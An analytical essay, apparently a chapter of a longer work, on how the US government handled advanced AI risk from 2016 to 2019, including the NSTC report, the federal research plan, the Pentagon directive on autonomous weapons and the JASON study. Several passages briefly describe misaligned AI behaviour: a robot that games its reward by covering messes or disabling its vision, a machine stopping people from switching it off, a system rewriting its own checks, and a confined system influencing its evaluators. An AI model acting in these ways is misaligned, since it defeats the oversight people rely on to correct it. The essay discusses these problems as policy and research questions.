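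Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language because nobody had quantified the risk of a malevolent AI. He cited OpenAI as proof that private ventures were already ahead in thinking about such problems, although OpenAI's Goodfellow was asking for public money in the same consultation. As with the fire insurance argument, the lack of an estimate is a stronger argument against costly restrictions than against research, which might help to produce one. Huw Price of Cambridge recalled that I. J. Good had once valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but had added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

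Bostrom, AAAI, OpenAI and the Chamber could all accept some public support for safety research, though not for the same reasons. OSTP could recommend it and the subcommittee could advise on research priorities, but as AAAI pointed out, Congress would have to provide additional money. Neither OSTP nor the subcommittee could impose Hibbard's transparency rule or Beltran's licences on a company. The consultation was also a poor way to judge how likely general AI was or when it might come, because OSTP had not asked for forecasts and had no means of weighing one submission against another. In its June notice, OSTP had said only that the workshops and the subcommittee's work "may feed into" a public report. The NSTC published that report on 12 October, five weeks after the responses and about three months before Obama left office.

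## What the October 2016 White House report said about superintelligence

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reached that conclusion in about one of its more than forty pages, most of which dealt with self-driving cars, drones, jobs, bias and weapons. The conclusion still carried official weight, since the council's Committee on Technology endorsed it and John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the cover letter.

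The NSTC described the fear of superintelligence fairly before setting it aside. It explained the idea of an intelligence explosion and wrote that people might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It then contrasted this outcome with the more hopeful view of many researchers, who expected intelligent systems to become helpers and teammates. In a footnote, it called an explosion far from certain and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually past human intelligence, which would still leave people living with machines more capable than themselves.

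### The argument in steps

The NSTC's reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are well founded.
3. The fears should therefore have little impact on current policy.

The NSTC gave a technical reason for the first step. It described narrow AI as a toolkit of separate methods and said each application seemed to require its own. Researchers had tried for decades to build general AI by extending narrow systems and had made little progress. Leading researchers also told officials that they saw no clear path to general AI.

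The argument depends mainly on its second step. If the same policies are best whether or not a danger is real, the government can choose them without knowing how likely the danger is. The NSTC needed the first step mainly to support the second, because a government that expected general AI within five years would probably want some different policies.

But the word "almost" leaves room for exceptions, and even one could matter a great deal. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion regardless and prevents $1 trillion of damage only if the fears are well founded. The measure is worth taking if the chance that they are exceeds one in a thousand. To decide, the government would need to estimate that chance, which the second step was supposed to make unnecessary. The NSTC did not list the policies it compared, so readers cannot tell which exceptions it had in mind or how large they were.

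Instead of special measures, the NSTC recommended working on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, while "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". This is close to Amodei's argument in Pittsburgh that distant dangers are extreme versions of accidents that can already happen. If he was right, engineers who fix present systems are also learning how to control later ones. The approach helps less with dangers that appear only in very capable systems, such as a machine stopping people from switching it off.

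### Whether the forecasts fit together

The NSTC gave four different indications of when general AI might arrive.

| Place in the report | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Cover letter | "Very unlikely" in the next 20 years, which means by October 2036 |
| Main text | Not for "at least decades", according to a consensus of private-sector experts |
| Footnote to the main text | Expert opinion ranges from 2030 to centuries from now |
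| Survey of AI researchers | Half the respondents thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040 |

The footnote is consistent with the cover letter if the experts who expected general AI around 2030 were a small minority. The survey from 2012 and 2013 is much harder to reconcile with the letter. Its median expert gave general AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Someone who accepts the 2040 estimate but thinks general AI very unlikely by 2036 has to put almost half of the total probability into the four years between. A straight line between the survey's two estimates gives about 40 per cent by 2036. The line is only a rough guide, but few people would call a chance close to 40 per cent very unlikely.

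The NSTC called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and sided with the private-sector consensus, perhaps because the officials trusted other experts more. It cited no survey or document for that consensus. It valued surveys mainly for showing how opinion changed over time.

The NSTC also gave good reasons to doubt long-range forecasts of any kind. It cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasting, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. A second review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. According to the NSTC, most of them predicted that general AI would arrive within the next 20 years. The NSTC used this history of excessive optimism, including early hopes for machine translation, as a reason to expect general AI to arrive late.

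The poor record of forecasting is also a reason for caution about the cover letter, which contained a 20-year forecast of its own. The letter's defenders could answer that a prediction of no general AI within 20 years would have been right in 1956, 1976 and 1996. That is a sensible reason to doubt the optimists, but it gives less support to a confident forecast in 2016, when the NSTC itself reported that the pace of recent progress had surprised experts.

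### Five policies as a test of the second step

One way to test the claim that the two sets of policies are nearly the same is to ask which particular policies a government that rejected the fears would still adopt. The NSTC did not make the comparison below, and readers could reasonably dispute some of the verdicts.

| Policy | A government that rejects the fears | What a government that shares them might add |
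|---|---|---|
| Funding safety research | Adopts it, to make cars and medical systems reliable | Work on problems that only more capable systems would have |
| Monitoring milestones | Adopts it, to follow the economy and foreign competitors | A legal duty on companies to report their progress |
| Incident reporting | Adopts it for cars and aircraft | Reports of unexpected behaviour inside laboratories |
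| Testing before release | Adopts it for products that could injure people or treat them unfairly | Tests for dangerous abilities, even in a system that nobody plans to sell |
| Licensing | Rejects it for AI in general | Licences for developers of the most capable systems |

Safety research is the best case for the NSTC. To explain the subject, the NSTC quoted five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, all of which concern a cleaning robot:

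- It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- It might cover up a mess, or disable its own vision, if its designers reward it for seeing no mess.
- It might throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't keep asking people what belongs to them.
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- It might apply habits from a factory floor in an office, where they are dangerous.

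Anyone selling such a robot would want these problems solved. The list also includes two of the four research topics that Bostrom proposed to OSTP, reward hacking and scalable oversight, but not the other two. A sceptical official might see little urgency in studying interruptibility, for example, because the machines of 2016 did not resist being switched off. A worried government would therefore choose some different projects and probably spend more on all of them.

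The NSTC based its case for incident reporting on transport. Commercial airlines share incident data, but the car industry had no comparable system, and only fatal accidents were sure to be recorded. Without data on near misses, a developer needs many more miles of driving to show that a car is safe. The NSTC recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry on sharing data. This reasoning would not lead an official to ask an AI laboratory about strange behaviour in an experiment, although a government worried about loss of control would want to hear about such behaviour early.

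At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore recommended writing a long list of possible bad outcomes and creating a test for each. The NSTC illustrated the need for such tests with a photo-captioning program that was accurate on a high percentage of photos but had labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Moore's method catches only the failures that somebody thinks to list. That may be tolerable for a captioning program, which the developer can correct after a complaint, but there might be no chance to correct a superintelligence. The NSTC's recommendation on verification applied to federal agencies that used AI to make important decisions about individuals, and placed no duty on the companies that developed the systems.

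Licensing is the clearest exception to the NSTC's claim. A government sceptical about superintelligence still has reason to license some uses of narrow AI, and the new US rules for small drones required a licensed operator. But it would have no reason to license AI developers in general, because it would expect no benefit to justify the burden. The NSTC reported a "general consensus" among respondents to OSTP's consultation that broad regulation was inadvisable for the time being. It did not mention Hibbard's request for a transparency law or Beltran's for licences.

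The NSTC's general method for deciding about regulation was to ask first whether existing rules covered a risk or needed adapting. This works for a self-driving car, since cars already have safety rules. No existing regime covered the loss of control of general AI, and the NSTC did not explain where officials should start then.

The NSTC could have said in its defence that Bostrom shared the fears and still called regulation premature. In 2016 he and a sceptical official would have agreed on many policies. Altman would have disagreed with them, since he wanted companies to give regulators regular demonstrations and to observe safeguards past a certain point. The disagreement is about whether there was any worthwhile policy in 2016 that only the fears could justify. Regular demonstrations are a plausible candidate, because they would have been a small burden on companies and officials would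 have learned a good deal from them about how close general AI was.

### Milestones and monitoring

Although the NSTC expected general AI to be decades away, it wanted the government to notice if that changed. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops and other meetings how a government could recognise that general AI was approaching. According to the NSTC, the researchers gave three types of answer:

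- **Broader tasks.** Narrow systems gradually take on a wider range of less structured work. A milestone would be a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- **Unified methods.** Researchers find a single method that handles many applications which previously needed several.
- **Particular technical problems.** Researchers solve a hard problem that opens a new way forward. Their most common example was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. A program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

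Each answer assumes a different route to general AI, so an official who watched for only one type of milestone could miss progress along the other routes. Some milestones are also easier for outsiders to see. Anyone can watch a robot clean a house, but an official would learn about a new method mainly from research papers or its developers.

The NSTC suggested other ways to follow the field, such as repeated surveys of experts, analysis of patents and publications, and prediction markets, where people can earn money from accurate forecasts. At the time, academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly announced their results, but the NSTC warned that competition might push the laboratories towards secrecy, which would make progress harder to monitor and could increase public concern.

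Four of the report's 23 recommendations concern monitoring and long-term research:

| Recommendation | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The NSTC's AI subcommittee | Monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and keep the list of milestones up to date. It should also consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". |
| 11 | The government | Monitor AI in other countries, especially with respect to milestones. |
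| 12 | Industry | Keep the government informed of general progress, including how likely companies are to reach milestones soon. |
| 13 | The government | Give priority to basic and long-term AI research. |

Recommendation 12 was the NSTC's only response to the problem of secrecy, and it relied on companies to share information voluntarily. A company with a lead over its competitors would have the most to tell the government and the strongest commercial reason to withhold it. Altman's proposed demonstrations would have addressed this problem better, at least if the law had required them.

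The NSTC based Recommendation 13 on economics, although the recommendation sounds as if it might cover research on superintelligence. A company pays the full cost of basic research while everyone shares the benefit, so companies do too little of it. The recommendation favours "high-risk" research, meaning projects that may well fail, not dangerous ones.

None of the 23 recommendations mentions general AI or superintelligence by name. The promise to invest in research on managing the challenges of more capable systems appears in the main text but not among the recommendations. The closest recommendation is Recommendation 19, in which the NSTC asked AI and safety professionals to keep developing a field of AI safety engineering. The NSTC did not ask any agency to fund this work, and it left federal research priorities to a companion plan.

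Recommendation 10 was advice from a committee in an administration with three months left in office. It set no dates for the reports and gave the subcommittee no budget. It did not oblige the administration that took over in January 2017 to continue the monitoring or read the results. Because the subcommittee was to brief senior officials but only had to consider informing the public, the monitoring could have stopped or continued for years without outsiders noticing.

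### Obama's interview

WIRED published its interview with Obama on 12 October, the same day the NSTC released its report. Obama had agreed to guest-edit the magazine's November issue and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI, according to MIT News. The two men had talked with the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, for more than an hour at the White House in August, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. The interview therefore shows what Obama thought while his officials were still preparing the report.

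Obama's view was close to the one his officials published. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He mentioned that general AI could be three or five decades away and said it might never come. He thought that if benchmarks showed it approaching, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

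That reassurance depends on a long enough interval between the warning and the danger. Secretive laboratories could shorten the interval, as the NSTC's own warning implies, and so could a system that improved quickly after reaching a benchmark. Safety research might also take decades, and would then need to start before any warning came. Obama presented the benchmarks as a precaution and acknowledged that he did not know the date. A president with five months left could easily start watching for them, but this was useful only if somebody continued to watch.

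### How reviewers received the report

The first reactions were mostly favourable. Lisa Hayes of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, told FedScoop that "the report was terrific" and that people were delighted to have a roadmap for future administrations. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) was less enthusiastic, noting that the White House had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was not pushing for broad regulation of AI.

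MIRI called the report "very promising", though it had more reason than most to object to the phrase "little impact". It welcomed the promise of research on longer-term capabilities and noted that the NSTC had discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper on the errors of past AI predictions. MIRI's director had asked OSTP for technical research and advised against broad regulation, so the report gave him much of what he wanted, at least in words. MIRI's optimism is harder to share because the report did not include the promise among its recommendations or make an agency responsible for carrying it out.

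Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the NSTC "wisely ignores" the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. He called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve. "Ignores" is too strong, since the NSTC discussed the idea, gave a forecast and recommended watching for milestones.

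Bundy was more critical of how the NSTC had treated nearer problems. It had not said how to get usable explanations from machine-learning programs, which doctors would need before taking responsibility for a diagnosis. It had little to say about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collected, and it had left jobs and autonomous weapons for later. His criticism matters because the NSTC's argument relied on the government dealing properly with present risks. If the government neglected those as well, it would not build the capacity that the NSTC expected to be useful later.

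Bundy also complained that the NSTC said nothing about public understanding of narrow and general AI. He wrote that people naturally assume a machine that plays Go brilliantly could at least cope with driving a car, and that they can't sensibly debate the singularity until they know this is false. His complaint was partly justified. The NSTC had explained the difference and warned readers against this mistake, but it had not recommended any effort to teach the distinction to the public.

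Bill Hibbard, who had asked OSTP for a transparency law, thought the report far too timid. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage that likened the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He argued that because human minds have a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He suspected that the officials knew this and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

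Hibbard's argument from physics supports the claim that general AI is possible, but it includes no date, so it does not contradict a forecast about the next 20 years. His suspicion about motives is plausible, given how many people in Pittsburgh feared a public backlash, but he offered no evidence for it.

He also worried about unequal intelligence, which the NSTC had barely considered. Human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, but artificial ones could vary greatly in size, as ships and buildings do. If wealth bought intelligence and intelligence brought more wealth, a few very intelligent systems and their owners would get further and further ahead of everybody else. Ordinary people would eventually be unable to follow the most important policy discussions. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, so safety research alone would not prevent it.

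Hibbard renewed his call for transparency, but accepted that openness could help people who wanted to build harmful systems. He proposed that the government look for powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He also noted that Volkswagen had hidden its emissions cheating in secret software, which suggested that even respectable companies needed checking. The NSTC asked for transparency mainly where state and local governments used federal money to buy AI for decisions about individuals. Hibbard's version would cost much more and be hard to enforce abroad, but unlike Recommendation 12 it did not rely on companies to volunteer information.

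In August 2016, before the report came out, Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, wrote about US policy in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*. Their paper shows what a more ambitious report might have contained. They rejected the view that it was too early for AI policy, which they attributed to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among others. Hassabis had said it was "much too early to think about regulation". They replied that policy includes much more than restrictive rules and can matter most while a technology is still young.

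Their proposals went further than the NSTC's in several ways:

- They supported a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, along the lines of Calo's proposal. As an example of the government's lack of expertise, they recalled that the Department of Transportation had needed NASA's help to investigate unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The NSTC also wanted more technical experts in agencies but proposed no new commission.
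- They wanted research agencies to set money aside for ethics, policy and safety, including ways of "safely controlling advanced AI systems". They also wanted this work inside technical projects, because similar research alongside the Human Genome Project had a reputation for having influenced neither policy nor the science.
- They wanted the whole government to study a range of possible futures, including one in which machines could compete with people across most cognitive tasks, and to ask how each agency should adapt.

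The last proposal challenges the NSTC's argument most directly. Both papers sought policies that would work whatever happened. The NSTC stated that present policies already did, while Brundage and Bryson wanted agencies to find out by working through different cases. This exercise would have shown whether the exceptions implied by "almost exactly the same" were important. The NSTC's best reply is that expanding the government's expertise might need new legislation, as Brundage and Bryson acknowledged, and the White House could not pass a law on its own in the last months of a presidency.

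### The forecast ten years later

The cover letter's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so half the period has passed. Nobody can confirm it yet, and people could disagree about whether it has already failed, because the NSTC gave no test for "broadly-applicable intelligence". A system might do most office work as well as people and still not meet the report's formal definition, which requires matching a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

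Later developments have weakened one part of the NSTC's reasoning. It thought that generalising from narrow AI had been infeasible because each application needed a separate method. Companies have since built language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, and a single model can translate between many languages and write poems and computer programs. This matches the NSTC's own example of transfer learning and is a large step towards its milestone of unified methods. An official who kept the list of milestones up to date would have had reason to expect general AI sooner than the cover letter suggested.

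AI can pass a milestone without being general, and general AI may still not exist by 2036. But the NSTC claimed only that the two sets of policies matched in the near to medium term. The closer general AI seems, the less a government can rely on that claim and the more it has to judge measures such as licences on their own merits.

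## The federal research plan and public money for AI safety

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) accompanied the October 2016 policy report and set out what kinds of AI research the US government should fund. It included research on keeping systems safe when they can rewrite their own software, but allocated no money for that research.

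The NSTC's AI subcommittee ordered the plan on 15 June 2016, which left about four months to write it. A task force of the subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies, wrote the plan. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, and Jason Matheny of IARPA co-chaired the task force, and John Launchbury of DARPA was a member. Matheny and Launchbury had both spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop, and the plan includes the verification, validation, security and control that Matheny had asked for there.

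### Seven strategies without a budget

The plan has seven strategies:

1. Invest in long-term AI research, including research on general AI.
2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Study the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, and design systems that respect them.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems.
5. Build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
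6. Measure AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out how many AI researchers the country needs.

The order of the strategies does not indicate their importance, and the NSTC did not rank them in any other way. An official with a fixed budget could not learn from the plan whether to cut a robotics project to fund a safety project.

The plan's general rule for choosing research is that government should pay for work that industry is unlikely to fund. Safety research fits this rule well, for the reason Anthony Aguirre had given in the public consultation.

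The plan had no legal force over budgets. The NSTC wrote that it was not defining research agendas for individual agencies, which could pursue priorities "consistent with their missions, capabilities, authorities, and budgets". An agency could therefore have spent nothing on Strategy 4 without breaking any rule. On the day of release, Popular Science reported in *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* that the plan was designed to guide federal spending on AI, which is accurate only in the sense that it offered advice.

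The plan closes by recommending a study of the research workforce and a framework for coordinating AI research across agencies. In discussing the framework, the NSTC added that funding programmes "may need to be established", but it did not specify which ones or how large they should be.

### Research on systems that rewrite themselves

The NSTC called the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable performance a "critical gap" in AI technology. Under Strategy 4 it gave four reasons why safety is hard:

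- The world contains too many situations for anyone to test them all.
- A system that keeps learning after its release may change in ways that are difficult to predict.
- The goals that programmers write down may not match the goals they intended.
- People may react to a system in ways that affect its safety.

The third reason also explains the robot vacuum cleaner's failure.

Most of Strategy 4 concerns systems that already existed or soon would. It covers explanations for users, trust, verification and validation, and defence against attacks. Its example is a NASA program from 2003 that learns what normal sensor data look like and flags anything unusual. NASA used it on the space shuttle, and Lockheed Martin later spent $70,000 testing it in a military transport plane and quickly saved ten times that amount on maintenance and delays.

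The last part of Strategy 4, on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", is two sentences long. In the first, the NSTC wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same process, although the NSTC made no claim here about how fast it would happen. In the second, the NSTC called for four kinds of research. The last column of the table below gives a difficulty with each kind that the NSTC did not discuss.

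| Research | What it means | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring architectures | Designs that check whether a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals | The system might also rewrite the part that does the checking. |
| Confinement strategies | Ways to prevent a system's release while people evaluate it | Evaluators have to read the system's output, which gives it a way to influence them. |
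| Value learning | Methods by which a system infers its users' values, goals or intentions | People often act against their own values, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide. |
| Value frameworks provably resistant to self-modification | Goals that a mathematical proof shows will stay the same however the system changes itself | A proof would preserve a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. |

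The last two depend on each other. If researchers could prove that a system would never change its goals, but did not yet know how to give it the right ones, they could build a machine that nobody could correct. The goals would need to include accepting correction, which is close to the problem of control in the research agenda by Russell and colleagues.

Value learning is also among the four topics that Bostrom recommended to OSTP. The NSTC did not mention interruptibility by name, but when discussing trust it listed the ability to recover control, for example through manual controls in vehicles, as a property of trusted systems. Confinement resembles Altman's suggestion that developers be required to work only on computers with no network connection, though the NSTC wanted research on how to do it rather than a rule requiring it.

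These two sentences are hard to reconcile with the NSTC's claim in the policy report that fears of superintelligence should make almost no difference to near-term policy. A government that rejected the fears would still want research on value learning, which could help household robots. It would have little reason to pay for proofs about self-modifying systems, because no system in 2016 could rewrite itself to any important degree. The NSTC had therefore recommended at least one kind of research that made sense mainly if the fears were reasonable.

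At the same time, the NSTC wanted the government to help build general AI. One heading under Strategy 1 is "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence". An agency could follow the plan by funding work on general AI and leave its safety to others, because the NSTC did not make one a condition of the other. When officials later asked for advice on revising the plan, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended caution about long-term research that could produce general-purpose or human-like AI. This was the first of 15 recommendations in its *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*.

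### The 2019 update

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which the Trump administration published that June, repeated the passage on self-improvement word for word. This is weak evidence that anyone still cared about the passage, because the council had reprinted the whole 2016 text with minor edits. It put new material in shaded boxes above the old sections and warned that some of the original details might be out of date. The council also reported that none of the nearly 50 responses to a public consultation had asked it to remove any of the seven strategies, which shows support for having a strategy on safety but not for any particular paragraph in it.

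The new material on safety is mostly about attacks. The NSTC wrote that researchers now better understood how AI systems could be made to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, for example through adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system), data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from) and model inversion (extracting information from a trained system). It admitted that technical solutions "remain elusive".

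In a more forward-looking passage of the new text, the NSTC called for methods for the safe and secure "containment" of AI that would keep pace with its capability and complexity. Containment is similar to the confinement discussed in 2016, but the new text on safety does not mention systems that improve themselves. In the box on long-term research, by contrast, the NSTC renewed its support for general AI and called for sustained work to achieve it. It also added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies, in response to the fast growth of private AI research.

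### Where federal money went

In its 2016 policy report, the NSTC estimated that the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research and development in 2015, with a preliminary figure of $1.2 billion for 2016. "AI-related" is a loose category, and the NSTC gave no separate figure for safety.

The White House argued that spending more on research would help the economy grow. The NSTC cited studies suggesting that total research spending was between a quarter and half of the best level for growth. Jason Furman, the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said in July 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". His argument was about productivity, and an agency could act on it by doubling its AI research without funding any safety work.

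In the 2019 update, the NSTC described several efforts that agencies had begun since the first plan. Those most relevant to safety were:

| Date | Agency | Effort | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | DARPA | AI Next campaign | More reliable, secure and efficient AI, and new methods for explanation and common-sense reasoning |
| October 2018 | Department of Transportation | Guidance on automated vehicles | Bringing self-driving vehicles into traffic safely |
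| December 2018 | IARPA | Two programmes, SAILS and TrojAI | Protection against attacks on AI systems |
| February 2019 | DARPA | GARD | Protection against attempts to deceive AI systems |

The NSTC gave no sums for any of these efforts. The vehicle guidance relied on companies to publish voluntary safety assessments and was not a research programme. Fourteen companies had published assessments by May 2019. The NSTC's list of new safety work omits NSF, although the NSTC elsewhere credited it with funding basic research in machine learning, reasoning and robotics. DARPA also had programmes on explainable AI and on assured autonomy, meaning evidence that a machine that learns will operate safely.

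All this work dealt mainly with present systems or their near successors. Some of it could also help with general AI, as Dario Amodei's argument in Pittsburgh suggests. For example, a technique for finding a trigger that an attacker has hidden in a trained program might one day help someone find an unwanted goal in a more capable one. But the agencies had good reasons to protect their own systems from attack even without this benefit, and nothing in the NSTC's descriptions suggests that they were motivated by concern about loss of control.

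### A comparison with private giving

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, almost two years before the federal plan came out. The institute used the money to start a grant programme, whose first round awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

That $7 million equalled about 0.6 per cent of the $1.1 billion the federal government spent on AI research in 2015. If more than that share went to safety, the government spent more on it than the institute did in its first round of grants.

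This threshold is uncertain, partly because researchers spend grants over several years. If the recipients spent the money evenly over three years, they spent about $2.3 million a year, and the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Counting all of Musk's $10 million as spending in 2015 raises it to 0.9 per cent. None of these figures includes what other donors gave to groups such as MIRI, and the federal total is approximate.

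If safety research includes verifying software and defending it against attacks, the government very probably passed even the highest threshold, since that would take only $10 million of a portfolio of more than $1 billion. If it includes only research undertaken because of general AI, private donors may well have spent more than the government. Not all of the institute's $7 million would count under this narrower definition, because its research agenda also covered law and economics, but the NSTC did not identify any federal programme that would.

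The government could easily have changed this. Richard Mallah had asked OSTP for at least 5 per cent of AI funding to go to safety and related work. At 2015 federal spending levels, that would have been $55 million a year, almost eight times the institute's whole first round.

### Whether the plan changed what agencies funded

The plan's clearest effect was on coordination. In 2016 NITRD had no working group for AI research, and the NSTC recommended that it consider forming one. By 2019 the group existed and reported government-wide spending on AI research in an annual supplement to the president's budget. It was a standing body, but it covered AI research in general rather than the risk from advanced AI.

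It is much harder to show that the plan moved money towards safety. The NSTC listed SAILS, TrojAI and GARD as efforts "supporting Strategy 4", but that does not mean the plan caused them. IARPA announced SAILS and TrojAI 26 months after the plan came out, under a different president. Officials from IARPA and DARPA had also helped to write the plan, so it may have recorded what those agencies already wanted to fund. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* fits this reading, since it describes agencies as investing in areas consistent with their own missions.

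A better test would be whether safety's share of federal AI spending rose after 2016, but the NSTC did not break down its 2015 and 2016 totals by subject. Without that baseline, the evidence shows at most that the plan gave research managers who already cared about safety an official document to cite when they asked for money.

The evidence that the plan had no effect is clearer for self-improving systems. None of the efforts the NSTC listed under Strategy 4 in 2019 dealt with systems that rewrite themselves. A researcher may have won an ordinary NSF grant for work on value learning, but that would not be a dedicated budget. Nearly three years after officials first called for the four kinds of research, they repeated the request in the same words without assigning it to an agency. The US government remained inactive on advanced AI risk in the sense defined earlier.

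## How US defence and intelligence agencies treated advanced AI

The Department of Defense had a binding rule on AI almost four years before the White House published its two reports. On 21 November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, on weapons that can choose their own targets. The Pentagon also commissioned a study of general AI in 2016, but mainly to find out how close anyone was to building it, even though defence and intelligence agencies seemed well placed to take the longer-term warning seriously. They fund a great deal of AI research and employ people to plan for unlikely disasters.

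### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator (quoted in DefenceTalk's *Pentagon*, 2012). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and test them again after any change to the system. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off.

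The department allowed three kinds of use under its ordinary approval procedures:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons that a person supervises, for defending bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example in electronic attack.

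Any other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive all but the legal part of this review for an urgent military need.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the US policy was the first any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was unimpressed by the directive. He thought the Department of Defense presumed that it would develop and use such weapons, and at first glance he took the directive as a flat rejection of the ban that campaigners wanted.

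The directive is still a useful answer to Stuart Russell's 2015 remark that nobody knew how to write regulation for AI. The Pentagon had written a rule for machines that nobody had built. It could do so because the rule defined the machines by a single act, attacking a target, and because the Pentagon's own staff and contractors would build them. General AI has no such single act to regulate, and the companies that hoped to build it were not under the Pentagon's authority.

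The directive covers weapons, however simple or sophisticated their software, rather than general AI. It exempts unarmed vehicles and systems for operations in cyberspace. A general AI that ran in a data centre and wrote software would fall outside it, even if the Pentagon owned the data centre. The department wanted to prevent "loss of control", but in its main statement of policy this means losing control "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who takes over a drone. The testing guidelines go slightly further by including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover a weapon that acts against its operators' wishes without outside interference.

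Later versions of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) kept this approach. The text as amended in May 2017 has the same exemptions. In a 2023 update, the department required weapons that use AI to follow its ethical principles for AI.

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, often in secret. The assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering sponsored its study of AI, which produced *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The first two days of briefings, 27 and 28 June 2016, were also the dates of the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, and John Launchbury of DARPA spoke at both events. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, who was then helping to write the federal research plan, also briefed the group. Russell spoke on the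 prospects for general intelligence on 6 July.

The sponsors wanted general AI and asked whether the science was ready. They wrote in the statement of work that intelligent machines did well in narrow, orderly settings and badly in the open, uncertain ones that matter in war. To build versatile machines, they argued, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". Only the last of their questions took up the concerns about danger in the open letter of January 2015.

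| What the Pentagon asked | What JASON answered |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge in general? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress was enormous but specific to each domain. |
| Can they build elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in large, uncertain settings? | Deep learning worked in some of these, notably city driving, but not by means of general intelligence. |
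| Do they understand human social thinking well enough to design systems that users trust? | No. |
| Do they understand it well enough for systems to represent their users' goals and plans? | The area had considerable potential, subject to doubts about reliability. |
| Can people trust, verify and control such systems? | Methods for checking them were "immature", and the department could help to improve them. |

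### How JASON judged the existential threat

JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed "existential threats" from AI "seem at best uninformed". It named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as the source of such claims. It reasoned that the fears concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small research area with far more publicity than results, while the rapid progress was in deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. JASON saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

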